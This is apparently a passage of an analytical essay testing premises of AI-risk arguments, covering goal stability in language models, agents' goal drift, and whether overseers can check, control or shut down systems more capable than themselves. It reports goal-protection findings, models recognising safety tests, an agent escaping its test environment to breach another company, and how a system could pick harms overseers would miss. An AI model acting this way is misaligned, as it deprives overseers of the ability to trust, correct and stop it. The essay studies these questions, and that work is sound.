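Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that completeness is the weak point. He points out that an agent may lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Someone unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg, whereas an indifferent person would choose the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap*, and an agent that has one can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

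Such an agent can avoid being exploited by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, it might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar for nothing. The policy rules out the second swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. Keeping the album never requires the agent to act against a preference, because it has none between the album and the egg. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them.

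*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this objection and adds that, even if the arguments worked, we would learn little from knowing that an agent is coherent. Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can choose what the function is defined over. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question maximises the number of times it says yes, but this gives us no reason to worry that it will defend that goal. The theorem also concerns preferences at a single time, so an agent could have coherent preferences today and different coherent preferences tomorrow.

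Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence arguments imply a pressure on systems to pursue goals, which is a weaker claim than the one Thornley attacks. The pressure could be economic. If an agent predictably sells a share for $10 on Monday and buys it back for $11 on Tuesday, somebody will notice, and its owner will pay to have the fault fixed. This would make goals more stable wherever instability loses money, but it wouldn't remove a preferential gap that costs the owner nothing. Finding out whether a particular system has a stable goal therefore requires looking at its behaviour.

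### Preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model to choose between pairs of them, swapping the order to offset any bias towards the option listed first. They then estimated a utility for every outcome and tested how well the utilities explained the choices. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and juice. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

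The same study offers some evidence of goal protection. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's own preference between two outcomes had flipped, and larger models tended to rate these futures lower when the flip was more severe. Goal-content integrity predicts this pattern, but the ratings come only from models' answers to questions. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that present models actively resist such changes.

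Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences affect how models work. They first repeated the choice experiment on seven newer models, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

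Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. So the rankings behave more like consistent opinions than like goals. But when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which no cause was named. Some consequences therefore do affect the work, and Zhou and Ackerman had chosen these causes as ones that training had probably taught models to avoid.

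Whether a model appears to have a stable goal can also depend on the choice of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that when models turn a person's description of their preferences into numbers, one stable dollar value for each item can't account for those numbers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. A goal that appears only under some forms of question is not stable in the sense that premise 2 requires.

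### Drift over long tasks

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models would keep to an assigned goal while running a simulated investment fund. They told the models either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch. The researchers scored drift from 0 (the model followed its goal as closely as it did without this pressure) to 1 (the greatest possible departure).

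When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. In the hardest setting, the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Every model drifted to some degree, and drift increased with the models' tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the task.

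When Menon and colleagues repeated the test, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had been mismanaging, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. Some models bought the right shares with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

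In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually went on pursuing profit. This was more likely habit than an attempt to protect the old goal, though an overseer might confuse the two. Standard models also tended to depart from the goal when they were given the record of another model that had done so, which suggests that they were continuing whatever pattern came before. The version of Claude that reasons before it answers was much better at switching.

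A drift score also depends on what the researchers count as the goal. Menon and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room, where they instructed the models to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressed the models to put the sickest first. Switching to the sickest patients counts as drift in the score, though many overseers would welcome it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still have no standard criterion for telling drift from reasonable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives. Without such a criterion, it is hard to certify that a system's goal is stable, even when it is.

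### Consistent and random failures

If a system pursues the wrong goal, its errors should point in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether models fail systematically or at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose a delivery robot is due at noon. If it arrives 4, 6 and 8 minutes late on three days, its bias is 6 minutes and its variance is about 2.7, so variance accounts for only 7% of its mean squared error. If it instead arrives 6 minutes early, on time and 6 minutes late, its bias is zero and variance accounts for all of the error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

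They measured it on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from scatter. This held even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their failures were at least as random as those of smaller models, although that trend was noisy.

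Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently. Based on all their results, the researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, overseers would still have to catch the accidents, but premise 5 would lose some of its support, because a system that fails at random has no stable goal to defend.

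However, the experiments could not have shown much of the danger Wiener described. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched what people wanted on them. Where the objective itself is wrong, they expect that mistake to become the main source of error as models improve, because both scatter and the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded should shrink.

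Developers can also reduce scatter directly. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. This method is hard to apply to agents, which can't undo an action such as a sale and average it with other attempts. But customers want agents that can finish long tasks, so developers have a strong reason to look for methods that work for agents too. If a system has a mistaken goal, removing only the scatter will make it pursue that goal more steadily.

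## Predicting and checking a decision one could not have made

A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal does harm when its bad decisions get past the overseers. Premise 3 is that this will happen because the overseers cannot check the decisions. Checking a decision is a different ability from predicting or producing it. *Predicting* a decision means knowing beforehand what the system will choose. *Producing* it means finding the same choice, or one just as good, without the system's help. *Checking* it means evaluating it once the system has proposed it or carried it out. People often defend Premise 3 by pointing out that the overseers could not have made the decisions themselves, which confuses these three abilities.

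People often have one of these abilities without the others. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty. Someone whose friend plays the same lottery numbers every week can predict which numbers the friend will play next week without knowing whether they will win. Premise 3 is only about checking, so an overseer's inability to predict or produce a decision supports it only when checking the decision requires the same knowledge.

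### Deep Blue's moves

Vinge's principle, the usual support for premise 3, is about prediction. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell turned him down, saying that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play at least as well, by playing the predicted move in each position. Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves. People who want a chess program that plays better than they do have to give up knowing every move it will make.

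The programmers still knew the program's goal, because they had built it to search for ways to win. As it improved, they could be more confident that it would beat a given opponent, even as its next move became harder to guess.

A thought experiment shows how these two kinds of uncertainty differ. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an amateur writes down the probability that it will play each legal move. A second program then picks its own moves at random, using exactly those probabilities. The amateur finds the two programs' moves equally hard to predict, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against the random program. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the amateur missed, while a surprising move by the random program is probably a blunder.

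The principle applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe, and it assumes that the person predicting has limited computation. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry objects that someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in theory, and Arbital allows for it by restricting the claim to prediction without a machine's help. But Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and more than a thousand years for a move that took it three minutes.

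Overseers can get around this limit by running a second copy of Deep Blue on the same position, which shows them the move before the original plays it. This predicts the move perfectly, but they still won't know whether it is a good one.

### When the overseers know the goal

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turns the principle into an impossibility claim. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which by definition is smarter than any person.

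The proof rules out predicting all of the system's decisions, but it allows for predicting many of them. Anyone who knows the rules can predict a superhuman chess program's next move when only one move is legal. The proof also doesn't cover a person with a copy of the system, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will behave in a particular way. But engineers can still write a particular program that is simple enough for them to prove it always stops.

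Yampolskiy also collects replies from people who think much remains predictable. Bostrom suggested that if we could work out the values of a superintelligence's builders, we could predict much about the world it would create. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities. An overseer who cannot predict the system's next action may still be able to predict where its actions will lead, or at least rule out some outcomes.

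If the overseers know the system's goal, they can often judge the system without understanding its decisions. For example, someone who knew that the recommendation website's objective counted only revenue and engagement could have predicted, before seeing any recommendations, that diversity and well-being would fall to their minimum. Similarly, a chess team that learns its grandmaster has been bribed knows it should find another player without studying the moves. According to Arbital, an agent that builds another agent also has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do.

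If the overseers don't know the AI's goal, a surprising decision might be brilliant or harmful. Suppose that one chess grandmaster in ten has taken a bribe to lose, and that an honest grandmaster's moves look odd to a novice one time in ten. If a careless cheat's moves look odd three times in ten, a single odd move raises the probability of a bribe from 10% to 25%. But a careful cheat can choose losing moves that look odd only one time in ten. An odd move then leaves the probability at 10%, and even over a whole tournament the novice would learn nothing from how the moves look and would have to learn from the results instead.

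Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though he thinks we can still make AI safer. The impossibility doesn't follow from his proof alone, because some limits hold whatever a system decides. For example, a chess computer connected only to a chessboard can't take money from a bank account, even if no one can predict its moves.

Overseers face a more serious obstacle if a system has what Arbital's contributors, quoted by Yampolskiy, call *strong cognitive uncontainability*. Such a system can win with options that people did not imagine, could not invent and would not understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. For example, a tenth-century general who captured the plans for a radio would not have known that the device could warn an army a hundred miles away. The same lack of knowledge that keeps people from predicting such a plan also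 keeps them from checking it. How likely this is depends on the domain. People know enough chemistry to be confident that no system will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, but they know much less about all the ways to influence a human mind.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Many plans are much easier to check than a radio would have been in the tenth century. Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If they divide by each prime number in turn, they will need 23 divisions to find that 83 works. Someone given the answer, 83 and 97, can check it with one multiplication. The difference grows quickly as the numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second,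 while finding it is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

Computer scientists capture the idea with a class of problems called *NP*. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a piece of evidence, called a *certificate*, that a computer can use to confirm it quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 100, and 83 is a certificate for it. The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

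The person checking a certificate does not need to understand how anyone found it. But the definition guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. A planner can prove that a delivery round can be shorter than 50 kilometres by showing the route, but may have nothing comparable to show if no such route exists, because that claim is about every possible route. Overseers face the same difference between showing that a plan has a flaw and showing that it has none.

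### A counterexample that anyone can check

The *Jacobian conjecture*, a problem in algebra dating from 1939, shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart.

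In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. He had found it using the company's AI model Claude Fable. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives the map in full. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

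- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

If the input is (*x*, *y*, *z*), the first coordinate of the output is

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

For the first point, everything vanishes except *z*, which is −1/4. For the second, *xy* is −3/2, so the formula gives

(−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Anyone comfortable with fractions can check the other coordinates in the same way. Confirming the determinant takes more algebra, but it is routine.

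Finding the map was much harder. Tao notes that one would ordinarily expect the determinant of such a map to vary from point to point. For it to be constant, more than a thousand terms must cancel, and there are far fewer coefficients to adjust. He therefore thought a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its computer check of the map to the day of the announcement. A day later, Tao wrote his post because the formula still looked to him like a "massive miracle". So mathematicians knew the counterexample was correct before they had a satisfying explanation of why it worked. Overseers can be in the same position, able to confirm a decision they could neither have made nor explained. A large capability gap therefore doesn't establish premise 3.

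### Proofs that a computer checks

Most proofs are far longer than this counterexample, and a tired reader can miss a bad step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes an alternative, the *formal proof*, which a computer checks exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows the rules. Since the software only has to apply rules, it can check proofs by a mathematician or an AI system far more capable than itself.

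Formal proofs used to take a lot of human work. According to Hales, the one for the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of code produced in 11 days. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 451 days to read it.

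A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The release was a much larger test of how people can check work they could not have done. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

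About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. Lean catches errors such as a wrong sign in a proof, but the withdrawals are weak evidence of how much the code helps. All three resulted from one mistake, and since about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, a single mistake placed at random would more likely than not have been in one without code.

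Someone still has to check that the code proves the right theorem. Xena gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean will reject any proof of it. A slip that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous. If the code accidentally required *a* to be both larger and smaller than *b*, no numbers would satisfy the condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a worthless theorem.

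For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. Even a correct statement can be a lot to read. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for some of the most unusual groups.

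The people doing the checking can also come to depend on the developer. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He could run the check only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

With Lean, the overseers therefore have to check only the statement being proved, rather than the whole proof. This is far less work, but they still have to make sure, as Wiener warned, that they have asked for what they really want.

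### Decisions without a test

Most decisions that people might hand to an AI system can't be checked with a proof, and sometimes the result comes too late to act on. If a pension fund's AI system makes an investment that will pay off or fail in thirty years, its overseers can eventually find out whether the decision was good, but by then they can't correct it.

In other cases, nobody can see what the alternative would have led to. A patient who recovers after an operation might have recovered without it. A randomised trial can show whether the operation helps patients on average, but not whether it helped this patient. Overseers can run trials when a system makes thousands of similar decisions, but not for a one-off decision, such as whether to close a port during a storm.

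People may also disagree about whether a decision was good even when they know all the facts, as they might about GPT-4o's strict verdicts in the war crimes appeal.

In all these cases, overseers at least know what they are missing, but a decision can also do a kind of harm that nobody thought to look for. A buyer can sit on a chair to check that it holds their weight, but they won't test the varnish for harmful vapour if they have never heard of varnish giving it off. A more capable system makes this problem worse because it can find actions with side effects that its overseers have never encountered. If the system is also trying to get a harmful decision approved and knows what the overseers check for, it can work out which harms they will miss.

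### Whether checking is easier in general

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such hidden defects are the normal case. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that he and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree because Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which would mean that people can safely delegate most kinds of work. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any of the ordinary goods around his house would reveal a defect that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid.

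NP doesn't settle the disagreement. By definition, it contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that checking is generally easy. For some tasks, finding an answer is easier than checking one. Anyone who has taken a programming course can write a program that eventually halts, but Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

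Defenders of delegation reply that overseers don't have to judge every program. Overseers who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Many websites similarly accept only a few formatting marks from visitors, because arbitrary web code is hard to check for malicious instructions.

This reply is right about halting, but the policy can block good decisions, just as a novice who vetoes every odd-looking move rejects some good ones. It also doesn't protect against a harmful decision that looks simple.

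Software bugs provide another argument for delegation. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike concedes that people will struggle to find the subtle bugs in a large program written by a language model. But if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. Methods such as critique and debate are based on this idea. However, confirming one bug doesn't show that the program has no others. Someone could hide a flaw in any part of the program, so the person checking has to cover all of it.

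Everyday experience also seems to favour Christiano's view. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and auditors often catch fraud with much less effort than it took to commit. But reviewers and auditors aren't expected to catch everything, and their work would be much harder if they were.

Whether partial checking is enough depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a contractor can gain $10,000 by cutting a corner and will lose $50,000 if caught. An inspector who catches one case in five makes cheating unprofitable on average, with an expected value of 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $50,000 = −$2,000. The same inspector would be nearly useless if the decision-maker did not fear punishment and each decision could do irreversible harm, since four in five such decisions would get through.

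Wentworth is therefore right that checking isn't easy in general, but people can still delegate a great deal of work, as Christiano's side argues. The sceptical case is strongest for rare decisions with irreversible consequences, where overseers need good grounds for believing that nothing is wrong.

When overseers can't check each decision, they can test the system on staged cases and hope it will behave the same way in real ones. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often recognise safety tests and occasionally change their behaviour in response. This weakens the evidence from such tests, and monitoring the system once it is in use may not make up for that. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable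 are weakening.

### How checkable different decisions are

Premise 3 is true of some kinds of decision and false of others.

| Kind of decision | Example | What overseers can check | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes with conclusive evidence | A counterexample or a machine-checked proof | The whole claim, before anyone relies on it | A claim that differs from the one they meant |
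| It produces something they can inspect | A computer program or a chair | Faults that they test for or that someone points out | Faults that nobody has thought of |
| It recurs often and has quick results | Delivery routes | Average results, compared with another method | Rare disasters, and harm that nobody measures |
| Its results come late | A thirty-year investment | The reasoning now, and the outcome when it is too late to correct | A mistake in a forecast that they can't judge |
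| It happens only once | Closing a port | The reasoning and the outcome | A much better option that nobody tried |
| It depends on disputed values | The war crimes appeal | The facts and the consistency of the reasons | A verdict that some of them would call unjust |

Premise 3 is false for decisions that come with conclusive evidence, if the overseers understand the claim. It is mostly false for routine decisions with quick results, as long as a rare mistake is tolerable. For other decisions, the overseers' checks can still allow serious harm, and the more capable the system is, the less the overseers can rely on their own judgement of its reasoning.

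A single recommendation can involve several of these kinds. If an AI system advises a hospital to remove a patient's tumour, a biopsy can confirm the diagnosis within days. Trials on other patients can show how much the operation usually extends life, but nobody will see how long this patient would have lived without it. The patient should decide whether the extra months are worth the pain.

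## Stopping a system that decides better than its overseers

Premise 4 is that overseers cannot counter a decision they recognise as harmful if the system resists, because a system that makes better decisions than they do will also win any contest over whether to stop it.

The best-known argument for the premise is Russell's comparison between using the off switch and beating AlphaGo. In an October 2019 *New York Times* essay, he extended it to chess, arguing that people who say they can always switch a machine off might as well say they can always play better moves than a superhuman chess program.

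The comparison with chess works when stopping the system takes several steps and the system can respond to each of them. Overseers may have to notice a problem, agree on what to do and then do it. If the system plans better than they do and can act in the meantime, knowing that they need to reach the switch helps them no more than knowing that the goal is checkmate helps a novice. But skill decides nearly everything in chess because both players start with the same pieces, take turns and follow the same rules until the game ends, while overseers and AI systems do not start on equal terms.

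Overseers have an advantage partly because they decide which tools, accounts and computers the system can use. A program that can only suggest delivery routes cannot affect its own power supply, however good its routes are. But these limits work only if engineers can enforce them. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and breached another company, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

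Overseers can also act first, by installing and testing an off switch before the system runs. This is less useful than it sounds, because they have to choose these precautions before they know how capable the system will be. They also start out in control of the electricity, hardware and money, although a company gives up some of that control when it gives an AI agent its passwords and payment accounts.

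A developer can stop an AI system without outplaying it, whereas a chess player who refuses to continue loses the game. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this training on hold. It reports that tightening security came at great cost and delayed its research. Stopping becomes harder once other people depend on a system. A hospital that has closed its manual booking desk, for example, cannot switch off its scheduling program without cancelling operations.

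### Chess with a head start

Chess players can measure how large an advantage must be to make up for a lack of skill by playing *odds games*, in which the stronger player starts with a handicap, such as a missing knight. In January 2016 the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him a different small head start in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. They drew three games and Komodo won the fourth. In 2020 Komodo gave the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon a whole knight in a six-game match, and Smerdon won 5–1.

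An extra knight was therefore more than enough for a grandmaster to beat an engine in 2020, but engines have improved since then. Versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, trained especially for odds play have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without one of their knights. Fast games favour the engine because the human has less time to work out how to use the extra piece.

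Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, can show how a fixed head start stops being enough. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Suppose a chess engine is rated 800 points above a grandmaster. In an even game, the grandmaster's expected score is 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose also that an extra knight is worth 1,000 rating points. With the knight, the grandmaster is effectively 200 points ahead and has an expected score of 76%. If the engine improves by another 400 points, the grandmaster is 200 points behind even with the knight, and the expected score falls to 24%. These figures are only an illustration, because a knight isn't worth a fixed number of rating points in real games.

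Some advantages last no matter how much the opponent improves. In chess, even a perfect player cannot win with only a king, because a lone king can never give checkmate. Similarly, if overseers have removed every action the system could use to affect its off switch, its skill won't help it resist shutdown, provided they haven't overlooked one. But overseers who rely on reacting slightly sooner than the system will lose their advantage as it gets faster.

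Overseers can reduce what the system can do instead of trying to match it. Similarly, a chess player with an extra knight usually tries to exchange pieces, because an opponent with fewer pieces has fewer ways to complicate the game.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses a controller needs. His *law of requisite variety* concerns a regulator, which tries to keep something steady, and disturbances, which push it around. *Variety* is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so two states make 1 bit and eight make 3 bits. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, give the law as

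*V*(*E*′) ≥ *V*(*E*) − *V*(*R*)

where *V*(*E*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) is the variety of the regulator, and *V*(*E*′) is the variety left over in the result.

Suppose the temperature in a warehouse may rise by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, which makes eight possible disturbances. The manager has a cooler with two settings, off and on, and turning it on lowers the temperature by 4 degrees. The manager's best policy is to turn it on when the rise is 4 degrees or more.

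| Rise before cooling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler | Off | Off | Off | Off | On | On | On | On |
| Rise after cooling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the cooler has 1 bit, so at least 2 bits must remain, which means at least four different temperatures. This holds for any policy, because the manager must use one of the two settings for at least four of the eight rises, and under a single setting four different rises lead to four different temperatures. To hold the warehouse at exactly one temperature, the manager would need a cooler with eight settings.

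When people apply the law to oversight, the AI system is the source of the disturbances and the overseers are the regulator. A more capable system can usually do more distinct things, so overseers with a fixed set of responses will control less of what it does. For example, OpenAI set a team of 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). No human team could respond separately to each thing those agents do.

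But the proof assumes that different disturbances lead to different results under the same response, and an off switch breaks that assumption. If a machine is heating the warehouse and the manager can unplug it before the temperature changes, the rise will be zero in all eight cases. A single response then handles every disturbance, though the manager loses whatever the machine was doing. Ashby's law is therefore a serious limit on steering a system in detail but a much weaker one on stopping it.

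The law also concerns the number of outcomes, regardless of whether they are harmful. If the goods in the warehouse can stand an extra 3 degrees, the four remaining outcomes are all harmless. Overseers need enough responses to avoid the outcomes they can't accept, which may be far fewer than they would need to control every outcome.

More switches will not help overseers who lack information. Wang and colleagues distinguish the variety of actions an agent can take from the variety of states it can represent internally, and the smaller of the two limits its control. If the warehouse thermometer showed only "warm" or "hot", a cooler with eight settings would do no better than one with two, because the manager could tell only two situations apart.

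### Whether a controller needs a model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which people usually summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Taken at face value, this would strongly support premise 4, because overseers who can't model a system that thinks better than they do could not regulate it.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that critics have complained that the theorem defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof does not clearly establish the headline claim. Roughly, Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds the same way to the same state of the system. The manager's rule of cooling for a rise of 4 or more meets this description. It is a "model" of the warehouse only in the sense that it assigns a setting to each temperature, and a cheap thermostat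 could apply it.

The theorem therefore doesn't prove that overseers must understand how a system works to control it, or that understanding it is enough. A meteorologist, for example, may have an excellent model of a hurricane and still be unable to move it.

Control engineers have a more precise result, the *internal model principle*. Under certain conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a device that perfectly cancels a hum of 50 cycles a second must contain something that oscillates 50 times a second. The classical proof covers linear systems, whose response doubles when the input doubles. Ruffini points out that no complete equivalent is generally available for nonlinear systems, which include neural networks. The principle also concerns perfect cancellation, and overseers can usually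 settle for less.

Ruffini proves a looser connection, measuring how simple a system's output is by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. If a regulator makes the output much simpler than it would otherwise be, the regulator and the system probably share a lot of information. They don't always, because an off switch can reduce a machine's output to an endless row of zeros while containing almost no information about the machine.

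### No general test for harm

Another argument for premise 4 comes from the theory of computation. Suppose the overseers wanted an automatic guard that worked out whether a program would harm people and stopped it if so. In a 2021 paper, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no such guard can work for every program. Their proof builds on Turing's result about halting and runs as follows.

1. Suppose a detector could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people.
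2. Take any program that does nothing harmful by itself, such as one that searches for a whole number with some rare property and halts when it finds one.
3. Write a second program that runs the search and, if the search ever halts, opens the floodgates of a dam above a town.
4. Running the second program harms people if the search halts, and otherwise does no harm.
5. The detector's verdict on the second program would therefore reveal whether the search halts. Since no method can reveal this for every program, the detector cannot exist.

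The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the system's intelligence. The search could be a few lines long, and the same reasoning applied to the computers of the 1950s, which people used without disaster. So the proof gives no reason to think that a system becomes harder to stop as it becomes more capable.

Overseers can also reply that they need to handle only the systems they choose to build. Engineers who want a dam controller can write one whose commands never open the gates beyond a safe limit, and prove this about that particular program. They can run the search with a one-hour time limit, so it always halts, and keep it disconnected from the gates. They can also reject any program they can't show to be safe, as they can with programs that may never halt, because Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out only a guard that is always right.

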